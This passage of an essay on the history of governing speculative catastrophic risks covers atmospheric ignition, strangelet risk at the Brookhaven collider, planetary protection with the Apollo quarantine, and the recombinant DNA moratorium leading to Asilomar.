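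Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In a 1991 interview, which appears in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. But in 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", which would mean that Buck had reported him correctly.

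Bethe's later reply was to the physicist Adrian Kent, who was trying to trace the figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected Buck's article. Kent also found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could have derived a probability. Compton may well have had a limit in mind, but there is no known calculation that he could have compared with it.

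Later work supports Bethe on the physics. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain. The hazard therefore did not exist, but the physicists of 1942 could not have known this without doing the calculations.

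Wartime secrecy limited the question to a few scientists and officials. AI Impacts quotes one scientist's complaint that it "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", after which officials kept noticing it and asking about it again. The public could not object before Trinity, but by March 1946 there had been "much public discussion" of whether a bomb could ignite the air, as Bethe (1946) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. That same month Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, raised a similar worry about the US Navy's plan to explode a bomb under water. He admitted he was no nuclear physicist, but thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider.

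### The Brookhaven collider

More than fifty years after the first bomb test, outsiders were the first to ask whether a new collider could cause a catastrophe. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State had built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at record energies. In July 1999, Scientific American printed a letter from a reader, W. L. Wagner, asking whether the machine might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another hypothetical danger, the strangelet, which he compared to a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact.

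Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about the collider's safety spread through the media, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risks. The Sunday Times ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". With experiments only months away, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possible disasters.

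*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Busza, Jaffe and two colleagues (1999), quickly dismissed black holes, because even on generous assumptions gravity in the collisions would be about 10^22 times too weak to form one. It also considered whether a collision might tip empty space into a different state that would destroy everything it reached. The four physicists thought this could be ruled out too, because natural collisions of similar energy had happened so often. They proposed a modest precautionary norm, that physicists ought to consider both dangers whenever a new machine reaches higher energies.

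Strangelets required more analysis. Ordinary nuclei contain up and down quarks. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb one nucleus after another, growing until it had consumed the Earth. This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough, the collider could make one, and the stable form of strange matter were negatively charged. Busza and colleagues thought each condition unlikely and considered the theoretical arguments alone enough to exclude the danger.

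Physicists also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include iron nuclei that have struck iron in the Moon's surface about 10^28 times in five billion years. The RHIC collider would produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

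In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), written at the European laboratory CERN, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz identified a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it makes will probably be moving fast and will break up in the lunar soil. In RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be left almost at rest and survive.

Busza and colleagues allowed for this in the final version of their paper by assuming that only one lunar strangelet in a million would survive. The limit on the risk then depended on which natural collisions they accepted as a fair substitute for RHIC's. The last column is RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions divided by the number of lunar collisions left after this reduction.

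| Lunar collisions accepted as comparable | Number after allowing for break-up | Upper limit on the risk over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 10^22 | 2 × 10^-11 (1 in 50 billion) |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^16 | 10^-5 (1 in 100,000) |
| Very heavy nuclei such as gold on iron, at lower energies | 10^17 | 2 × 10^-6 (1 in 500,000) |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^11 | 1 (no limit at all) |

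Busza and colleagues relied most on the first row, because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. Secondary accounts often leave out the last row, and AI Impacts misstates 10^-5 as one in ten thousand.

Dar and colleagues used stars instead of the Moon. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space, much as the beams do in RHIC. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the surrounding gas until the gas formed a star, which it would then consume in an explosion resembling a supernova. If p is the chance that one collision makes a slow strangelet, then the fraction of stars containing one would be about 10^16 × p. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would lose 2.5 × 10^16 × p stars a year this way. Astronomers see about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers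 would have noticed if strangelets had raised that number by half. So p must be below 10^-19. RHIC's planned 2 × 10^11 collisions therefore carried a total risk of less than 2 × 10^-8, or 2 in 100 million.

The stellar argument also had a gap. A strangelet that lasted a fraction of a second could do its damage at RHIC but would decay in space long before a star formed. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) listed ways the limits could fail. Busza and colleagues thanked Kent and Wagner, whose letter had started the affair, for correspondence about short-lived strangelets. They conceded that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory limit under worst-case assumptions, though they considered those assumptions highly contrived.

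### How small is small enough?

Dar and colleagues had called their limit of 2 × 10^-8 "safe and stringent". Kent objected in 2003 that nobody had compared it with the size of the loss. Six billion people were alive at the time, so a risk at that limit meant 120 expected deaths. With the weakest of the usable lunar limits, 10^-5, the figure is 60,000. Kent thought it plain that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. People are generally averse to large losses, so he argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the equivalent number of certain deaths.

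Alvaro De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. His objection would have been fair if Kent had presented the result, 120, as a forecast, but Kent stressed that an upper limit is not an estimate and that the true risk might well be zero. He argued that the limit alone could not show the collider was safe, so the case for its safety had to depend on the theoretical arguments, which he did not assess.

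Kent also found an error in how the physicists described their results. Dar and colleagues had written that, under their limit, RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as the limit allowed, 2 × 10^-9 a year, running it that long would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues had at first said that some of their weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew the phrase and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable.

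Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on radioactive waste, which he read as forbidding a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Treating the deaths of six billion people at least as strictly gives a limit of roughly 10^-15 a year. Counting the future generations who would never be born lowers it to about 10^-22. Some physicists and officials preferred to accept a new danger if its risk was much smaller than that of a large asteroid strike. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not be excused on the grounds that many more die naturally. He accepted that the benefits of research might justify some risk, though that would not make the risk negligible.

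Kent wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, as space agencies had done for the contamination of Mars. He also wanted research on whether the experiment met the limit to begin well in advance, and experts with no stake in the result to take part in the debate. Brookhaven's review met none of these conditions. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly based on the first version of the review, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again after the revision. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

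### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kent's calculation takes the physicists' limits at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far anyone should trust such small numbers. A calculated risk is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed, the full probability is:

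P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The report's own estimate contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility of a flaw contributes one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The total is about a thousand times the report's figure. By this reasoning, making the calculated number even smaller would hardly change the real risk. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, once spoke of odds below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at a later collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself.

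An assumed error rate of one in a thousand is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that leading journals give. Physics papers may contain fewer errors, but the supernova argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far more than the calculated risk of 2 in 100 million.

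Weapons physicists made a serious error of this kind in predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States carried out in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. They were working in a mature science, understood the underlying theory, and knew that lives depended on the result. But their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, and those reactions supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

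Castle Bravo shows that P(¬A), the probability that an argument is flawed, can be far from negligible even when experts are careful. It does not show that the physicists of 1945 were lucky. An error by a factor of two to four could have used up the safety margin in LA-602 where it was thinnest, but only at temperatures that no bomb could produce in enough air.

The collider reviews also contained a flaw. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's long survival would look the same to them whether such disasters were impossible or just hadn't happened here yet. They corrected for this using the estimated ages of planets and still put the risk from colliders below 10^-12 a year. By then RHIC had been running for five years, relying on the flawed safety argument.

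This history suggests that the argument of Ord and colleagues is weakest on P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety case is flawed. Finding a flaw does not make the catastrophe likely, and they admit that people have very little idea what value to give this probability. Their million-to-one figure is an illustration. One objection is that uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk. They answer that when the calculated figure is already close to zero, it can hardly go lower. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that this is harmless. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, failing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to end the world.

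Extra arguments reduce the risk of error if they do not all depend on the same assumption. Dar and colleagues had warned that their method gave a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller for heavy-ion experiments at CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider, and advised more work. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against the danger that critics feared from black holes made there. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. Third, if they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

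Ord and colleagues thought this case much stronger than a single argument, but still wanted further analysis before the collider ran. For future assessments, they recommended that one team try to measure the risk while another tries to prove that the danger is real, with each team repeatedly criticising the other's work.

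## Planetary protection: rules against microbes that may not exist

Kent wanted people to settle risk limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and his model was the limit on contaminating Mars. That limit is part of planetary protection, the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying life between worlds. Forward contamination would take Earth's microbes to another world, and back contamination would bring alien microbes to Earth. Nobody has found a living thing from another world or seen an Earth microbe grow on one. Yet governments had agreed to guard against both kinds of contamination before any spacecraft reached the surface of Mars or any astronaut walked on the Moon.

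### From a dinner conversation to a treaty

In 1957 the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg had dinner in Calcutta with the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. According to *When Biospheres Collide*, a NASA history of planetary protection (Meltzer 2011), Haldane wondered whether the Soviet Union would explode a nuclear bomb on the Moon to mark the fortieth anniversary of its revolution. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October that year. Lederberg feared that military and propaganda aims would crowd out science, and he began to warn officials that spacecraft could carry microbes to other planets.

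The council of the US National Academy of Sciences took up the warning on 8 February 1958. Its resolution, recorded in the *Addendum to Minutes of the Meeting of the Council* (1958), urged scientists to plan so that early missions did not "compromise and make impossible forever after critical scientific experiments". The council also asked the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies, to study the danger.

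The federation set up a Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration (CETEX), which met in The Hague in May 1958. Its members thought no known cell could multiply on the Moon, which has no water and almost no air. They worried more about the Moon's chemistry, because they estimated that its whole atmosphere weighed 10 to 100 tons, so the exhaust of a single landing rocket could alter it. Because Mars seemed to have water, nitrogen and sunlight, they recommended sterilising any craft that might reach it, on purpose or by accident.

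CETEX lacked the data to write a full code of conduct and asked for a larger group to do it. At a meeting on 2–4 October 1958, a year after Sputnik, the federation founded the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which still issues the international guidelines. In October 1959 NASA, then a year old, ordered that every payload that might hit a celestial body be sterilised.

COSPAR set its first numerical limits in 1964. A craft built to land on a planet had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism. An unsterilised craft meant only to fly past or orbit could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet. Mission controllers can easily reduce the risk of impact by aiming the craft to miss at first and correcting its course in steps, so that if they lose contact early, it will miss the planet.

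The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 turned the norm into law. Article IX requires states to explore "so as to avoid harmful contamination" of other worlds and to avoid harmful changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. The treaty does not define harmful contamination, and COSPAR cannot compel anyone to follow its guidelines. But the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) found no serious dispute over the article in fifty years.

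### Why the norm formed so fast

Very few people had to agree, and only two countries could launch anything into space. In January 1958 a correspondent at the National Science Foundation (1958) sent Lederberg a short list of officials to write to, including the president of the Academy, and the Academy's council acted eleven days later.

The people who wrote the rule were also the ones contamination would harm. If an Earth bacterium reached Mars first, a biologist who later found life there might not be able to tell where it came from. Contamination could also spoil lifeless material. Lederberg and Cowie (1958), in *Moondust*, suggested that undisturbed lunar dust might hold a chemical record of life's origins. Material self-interest helped too. Lederberg's warnings won biologists a place in the space programme and a share of its money, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Launching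 a New Science*, and his own laboratory received more than $500,000 in grants.

With no accident to reason from, Lederberg compared the danger to familiar cases of organisms spreading out of control in a new place. Scientists disagreed about how far the comparison went. Norman Horowitz, a geneticist in Lederberg's own advisory group, thought a plague from space required three unlikely things: that other planets had microbes, that these were dangerous to people, and that nobody could cope with them if they escaped. He considered the combined risk so small that he would rather accept it than wait beyond his lifetime for a sample of Martian soil. He argued that even if Columbus's crew had brought syphilis back to Europe, Europeans would still have judged the voyages worthwhile.

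Aaron Novick, another member, angrily pointed to the myxoma virus, which had killed 99 per cent of the rabbits it was first released among in Australia, and said that syphilis might have done the same to Europe. Lederberg replied more mildly that modern scientists, unlike Columbus, could explore and take precautions at the same time. Novick's example shows that the loss could be enormous, but it doesn't make Horowitz's first condition, that the microbes exist, any more likely.

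Cold War rivalry might have blocked the proposal. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, left it to the international federation so that nobody would have to persuade other countries to accept an American idea. When the Soviet Union threatened to leave COSPAR, complaining that Western members dominated it, the members opened the committee to any country active in space research and gave each superpower a permanent vice-presidency. The arrangement never gave either side a way to verify the other's precautions. American engineers shared details of how they built their spacecraft, while Soviet officials said little more than that theirs would be decontaminated.

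The promise also required almost no work in 1958, when nobody had a craft ready to land on a planet. Objections began the next year, when engineers had to carry it out. John Townsend, a manager at NASA's Goddard centre, complained that he had no biologists to supervise the work, no clean rooms and too few staff, and he doubted that anyone knew whether the danger was real.

### A formula with one unknowable term

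In 1969 COSPAR adopted a broader limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet during the whole period of biological exploration, which it assumed would last twenty years and include about 100 missions. The United States and the Soviet Union each received an allowance of 4.4 in 10,000, and all other countries shared the remaining 1.2 in 10,000. NASA then divided its share among its missions.

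The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) gives the calculation behind the limit. The probability of contamination, Pc, is the product of six terms:

Pc = N0 × R × PS × PI × PR × Pg

| Term | Meaning | Where an estimate can come from |
|---|---|---|
| N0 | Number of organisms on the craft before sterilisation | Growing colonies from samples, which can miss 99 per cent of the microbes present |
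| R | Fraction left after sterilisation | Laboratory tests of heat treatment |
| PS | Chance that an organism survives the flight and the descent | Tests of radiation, vacuum and heat |
| PI | Chance that the craft reaches the surface | Records of earlier flights and crashes |
| PR | Chance that the organism escapes from the craft | Engineering models |
| Pg | Chance that it then grows and multiplies | Very little |

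NASA's two Viking landers, launched to Mars in 1975, provide realistic numbers for the first two terms. After cleaning, a lander could carry up to 300,000 spores, the dormant form in which some bacteria survive harsh conditions, on its surfaces. NASA then baked the lander in dry heat, which it credits with cutting the number by a factor of 10,000, to 30. Because NASA gives this credit for the heat treatment itself, nobody counted the remaining spores.

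If every spore survives the trip and escapes, PS, PI and PR all equal 1, and the result depends on the number of spores and on Pg, the chance of growth.

| Spores on the lander | Pg = 10^-10 | Pg = 10^-8 | Pg = 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (cleaned only) | 3 × 10^-5, passes | 3 × 10^-3, fails | 30, fails |
| 30 (cleaned and baked) | 3 × 10^-9, passes | 3 × 10^-7, passes | 3 × 10^-3, fails |

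(A result of 30 cannot be a probability. The formula works only when Pc is small, and here contamination is almost certain.) At a growth probability of 10^-10, the lander doesn't need baking, because 300,000 spores already meet the limit of 10^-3. At 10^-4, even the baked lander is at three times the limit. Baking determines whether the lander meets the limit only if the growth probability is between about 3 × 10^-9 and 3 × 10^-5, a range of four orders of magnitude.

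Scientists' estimates of Pg, the chance of growth, varied by ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. In 1962 L. D. Jaffe, a NASA scientist, had put it close to 1, based on tests with Earth organisms in simulated Martian conditions. In 1978, after Viking, a committee of the National Research Council put it below 10^-10 on the surface away from the poles, 10^-8 beneath that surface and 10^-7 at the polar caps. The committee gave these figures "reluctantly", because NASA needed a number to work with. With these figures and the other terms at 1, an unbaked lander could sit on the surface but not dig.

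NASA allotted the two Viking flights a combined 2 in 10,000 risk of contaminating Mars, and *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* calculated a risk of only 6 in a million for each lander. But an increase of one or two orders of magnitude in Pg, well within the range of expert opinion, could have eliminated the margin between the two figures. The physicists who tried to bound the risk of a collider had a similar difficulty, because their limits also depended on an input that nobody could measure.

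In 1984 COSPAR gave up the calculation and sorted missions into categories by destination and type. A mission to a body of no interest for the origin of life has no requirements, a flight past Mars has some, and a Mars lander has many. Since 1994, a lander without life-detection instruments has only had to be as clean as the Viking landers were before they were baked. If a lander carries such instruments, at least the parts that handle samples must be as clean as the Viking landers were after baking.

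The categories are easier to apply and audit than the formula, but they still depend on the unknown probability of growth, Pg. The National Research Council points out that any fixed standard of cleanliness rests on an unstated assumption about growth. If an agency accepts 300,000 spores and wants a risk below 1 in 1,000, it is assuming that Pg is below about 3 in a billion, with the other terms in the formula set to 1. When agencies used the formula, people at least had to write that number down and argue about it.

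### The Apollo quarantine

Back contamination received less attention until astronauts were about to go to the Moon. According to a National Academies chronology, NASA's design for a lunar sample laboratory still included no quarantine in early July 1964. Later that month, scientists and officials met to discuss the danger. They thought the risk was real and the possible consequences profound. They also thought people would probably fail to contain a microscopic organism, so a quarantine could at best slow its escape while scientists looked for a countermeasure.

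The Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* describes a 2023 paper in the journal *Isis* for which the historian Dagomar Degroot examined NASA's archives. He found that NASA officials knew the quarantine would probably fail to contain a dangerous organism, yet told the public they could protect the planet.

The design was thorough on paper. The astronauts, their capsule and their rocks would go into the Lunar Receiving Laboratory, an 86,000-square-foot building in Houston. The crew would stay there until three weeks after leaving the Moon, in case an illness was slow to appear. Technicians would expose more than 100 species of animals and plants to lunar dust. The air pressure inside would be lower than outside, as biologists wanted, so that air would flow in and nothing would drift out. Geologists had wanted higher pressure so that air would flow away from the rocks and keep them clean.

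Outside agencies had some power over the plan at first. The US Public Health Service could refuse to let the astronauts back into the country. In August 1967, after eighteen months of negotiation, the agencies on the committee overseeing the quarantine agreed not to take any action affecting the lunar programme unless all members recommended it. NASA was a member, so it could veto any restriction on itself.

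The committee lost its most important argument, that a ship should lift the sealed capsule from the Pacific with the crew inside. NASA's engineers had serious reasons to refuse. Without ventilation, the astronauts could die from the heat. A filter that caught 99.9 per cent of bacteria would cut the airflow by about 83 per cent, and a fan strong enough to make up for it would add about 470 pounds. In a heavy swell, the ship's crane might have to bear 44,000 pounds, but its limit was 32,000. Wolf Vishniac, the Academy's representative, suggested that divers fit a filter and a powered fan over the vents from outside. NASA rejected this too, partly because of the danger to the divers.

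The Apollo 11 capsule drew in outside air as it came down, and its crew opened the hatch in the ocean. To remove lunar dust, NASA relied on vacuuming the cabin and repeatedly filtering its air on the way home. Its model predicted that about 10^-90 per cent of the original airborne dust would remain after 63 hours. The chance that the model was wrong was vastly larger than that, and dust that clung to clothes or surfaces would never have reached the filters. The dust irritated the astronauts' skin, and Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin slept in their helmets and gloves on the Moon because of it.

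The laboratory was barely ready in time for Apollo 11. Inspectors listed 140 deficiencies in December 1968, and containment failed in every laboratory in the building during a rehearsal in March 1969. One engineer proposed testing the barriers with the bacterium that causes Q fever, which is hardy and spreads easily through the air, but managers feared that it would sicken staff just before the launch. After a final inspection in May, NASA certified its own repairs, and inspectors did not return to check them. Officials signed the last certificate less than 24 hours before the capsule splashed down on 24 July.

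Breaches began at once. The astronauts found salt water inside their isolation suits, which suggested that the suits leaked. A photo technician picked up a film magazine that Armstrong had dropped on the Moon and found his hand black with dust. A sample bag leaked, gloves ruptured on the sealed cabinets, and an autoclave, or steam steriliser, sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. In all, 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to join the quarantine. The written procedure was also flawed, because an astronaut who became seriously ill would have left quarantine for a hospital.

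Degroot concludes that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed". IFLScience's *After Returning From the Moon, the Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* quotes John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, as saying that if lunar organisms able to reproduce in the ocean had existed, "we would have been toast". The historian Jordan Bimm called the quarantine security theatre. It resembles the symbolic plans that Clarke studied, although the planners in Clarke's cases often believed in their plans.

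The scientists of 1964 expected leaks and hoped only for delay, so a torn glove did not in itself mean their plan had failed. Staff usually noticed when they had touched lunar dust, and went into isolation. That defence does not cover what NASA told the public, or the open hatch, which would have released any lunar organism into the Pacific before the quarantine had properly begun. The engineers may have been right that keeping the capsule sealed put three men in serious danger, but NASA then had to choose between an immediate, familiar risk to its crew and a remote one to everyone else, and it did so largely by itself.

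### Did the rules relax because of knowledge or cost?

Space agencies have loosened several of these rules since the 1960s. The norm worked as it should if they did so because they had learned that the hazard was small, but if their reason was the expense of the rules, they might have loosened them for a real hazard too.

NASA first retreated from sterilisation mostly because it seemed to damage spacecraft. It had tried to sterilise its Ranger probes to the Moon by baking their components at 125°C for 24 hours, then filling the rocket's nose cone with a toxic gas. Treating only the surfaces would have left microbes alive inside electronic parts, and a crash could release them, but the heat strained those parts. The project manager listed sterilisation 14th among 16 competing requirements. The first five Rangers all failed, and many people blamed the heat, although the first two had not been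 baked. By November 1962 NASA had ordered an end to the baking.

NASA justified the change by citing the prevailing scientific opinion that microbes could hardly multiply on the Moon. But CETEX had reached that opinion in May 1958, before NASA ordered any sterilisation, so it supported the change but did not prompt it. By 1962 the programme had to explain a run of failures and meet President Kennedy's deadline to land a man on the Moon within the decade.

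The lunar quarantine is the clearest case of a precaution that people dropped because they had tested for the hazard. Pugel (2017), in a presentation on the Apollo programme, lists the samples from Apollo 11, 12 and 14 as the ones NASA handled under restriction. Scientists examined rocks and dust from these three landing sites and found nothing harmful, and later crews did not go into quarantine.

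Mars falls somewhere between the two. By 1967 scientists were arguing that the limits were too strict, in one paper because microbes inside a spacecraft were very unlikely to get out or grow, and in another because Soviet probes might already have contaminated the planet. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg replied to both in *Contamination of Mars* (1967). The second argument should worry anyone who relies on a shared norm, because it treats one country's suspected carelessness as a reason for everyone else to stop trying.

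Viking then found a cold, dry surface, which lowered estimates of the chance that microbes from Earth could grow there. A 1992 report judged that chance too small to matter and recommended exempting most landers from full sterilization. It kept strict standards for craft that would look for life, because a few microbes from Earth could cause a false detection even without multiplying. New data supported the 1992 change, though NASA had commissioned the report with a new series of missions in mind. The 1984 switch to categories had less to do with Mars. NASA wanted to simplify its procedures and rely less on mathematical models, which required a probability of growth that nobody could credibly estimate.

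Rules based on evidence should also tighten when the evidence points to greater risk, and COSPAR's did. In 2002 it added a stricter category for "special regions", places on Mars where liquid water may occur and Earth organisms might grow. Pictures from orbit had recently shown gullies that running water might have cut. A lander bound for a special region must be as clean as the Viking landers were after heat sterilization, whether or not it is looking for life. Concern about cost alone would not have led COSPAR to add this requirement.

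### Private missions and samples from Mars

COSPAR still sorts missions by category, but the conditions that made planetary protection rules easy to follow are disappearing. The National Academies' review credited the rules' success partly to the small number of countries involved, American leadership, the lack of human missions after Apollo, and the absence of private missions that raised planetary protection concerns. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, but in 2018 no US agency had clear authority to enforce planetary protection on a private flight to Mars.

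In April 2019 a privately built Israeli lander, Beresheet, crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive long periods without water. An American foundation had included them in its payload without announcing it beforehand. They almost certainly cannot grow on the Moon, so the harm was slight, but the episode showed how easily a small private group could bypass a norm that had depended on a few national agencies.

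In July 2020 NASA relaxed its rules for most of the Moon but kept documentation requirements for the poles, where ice may hold chemical evidence, and for historic sites. A companion directive began to set out rules for sending people to Mars. Astronauts cannot be sterilized with heat, and a crewed landing will bring microbes within reach of the surface whatever precautions engineers take. Governments will then have to decide what the treaty's phrase "harmful contamination" means, which they have avoided doing since 1967.

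Returning samples from Mars revives the older fear of contaminating Earth. Under COSPAR's rules, a mission returning material from Mars must seal or sterilise anything that has touched the planet, and monitor the containment throughout the return to Earth. The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) quotes the policy that Earth "must be protected from the potential hazard" of returned matter. NASA's planetary protection officer, Nick Benardini, said in 2023 that the agency was designing these protections in from the start and would be frank with the public about the risk, both of which Apollo's managers had failed to do.

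Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports that a former Pentagon strategist and a biologist who studies invasive species want NASA to build a containment laboratory on the Moon, because they think no building on Earth would be good enough. Empty space would then separate any leak from Earth's biosphere. But the laboratory would cost far more than one in Houston, and staff returning to Earth could bring microbes with them.

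NASA may not be responsible for containing the first samples from Mars. In January 2026 the US Congress declined to keep funding the agency's existing sample-return programme, whose estimated cost had reached about $11 billion. China has announced plans to launch Tianwen-3 around 2028 and bring Martian material back about three years later. By 2018 every spacefaring country had said it would follow COSPAR's guidance. But COSPAR cannot inspect a laboratory or delay a landing, so the government that launched a capsule will decide whether it is safe to bring down.

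## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: research halted before any harm

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that takes up this DNA copies it whenever it divides, and may start making whatever the new genes code for, such as human insulin.

In the early 1970s the biologists who had developed recombinant DNA technology put off some of their own experiments because they feared creating a new disease, although nobody had fallen ill. AI Impacts points out that they had no theory good enough to calculate the risk, whereas the Los Alamos physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the air.

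### From one experiment to a moratorium

In June 1971 Robert Pollack was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York when he learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells, and Pollack worried that the resulting bacteria might cause cancer in people, as he and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022). He and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter of warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it. Pollack also telephoned Berg.

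Berg was annoyed and found the objection hard to believe, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), which draws on interviews with Berg and two other biologists. But he asked other people what they thought. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that he described his work that summer at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued about the hazards over beer until midnight. He also consulted Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who to Berg's surprise had no comment, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025). Berg's group made the joined molecule in 1972 but did not put it into bacteria.

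One laboratory's restraint was enough only while very few people could do the experiment. Berg's method required rare enzymes and a lot of skill. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference, a small scientific meeting, about a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms, which Berg later said a high-school student could have used.

People at the meeting saw the danger at once. They voted overwhelmingly to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, and a smaller majority voted to publish the letter. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote that no hazard had been established but that "prudence suggests that the potential hazard be seriously considered" (quoted in Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*).

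The Academy set up a committee chaired by Berg. In July 1974 its members published a call for a voluntary moratorium on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on giving them DNA from viruses that cause cancer. They asked only for care in joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Berg told Discover that moving *E. coli* genes into *E. coli* was something "you can do in your kitchen sink", but that putting toxin genes into a bacterium that lives in people did not sound like a great idea. The committee kept the list short partly because it wanted other scientists to accept it.

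As far as anyone can tell, scientists, including many who thought it unnecessary, observed the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. No law or funding rule required them to. David Baltimore, who sat on the committee that called for the moratorium, had doubted that such a small group could get others to stop, since nobody had tried before.

### The vote at Asilomar

The moratorium was meant to last until an international conference could review the risks. The conference took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Sundaram counts some 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist among the participants. The organisers also invited twelve journalists. Berg thought a meeting about risk alone would bore scientists, so he included talks about the science.

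Boyer called the week a nightmare. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method with him, complained of an almost religious fervour and said people who disagreed were afraid to speak.

On the last evening, lawyers explained the legal consequences that scientists and their institutions could face if the research hurt somebody. One of them, Roger Dworkin, had written to Berg to ask for a place on the programme. Everyone in the room was familiar with lawsuits, though nobody had ever seen an epidemic caused by recombinant DNA. Berg recalled that some of the scientists "blanched", and he thought the session changed the outcome.

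The organisers had decided not to allow a vote on their recommendations because they expected to lose it. Sydney Brenner, who was one of the organisers, asked for a vote anyway, and no more than five or six people voted against any paragraph. Cohen voted no, and he remembered seeing two others, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, do the same. Watson had signed the call for a moratorium, and Lederberg had campaigned in the 1950s to protect other planets from microbes.

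### Containment graded by presumed danger

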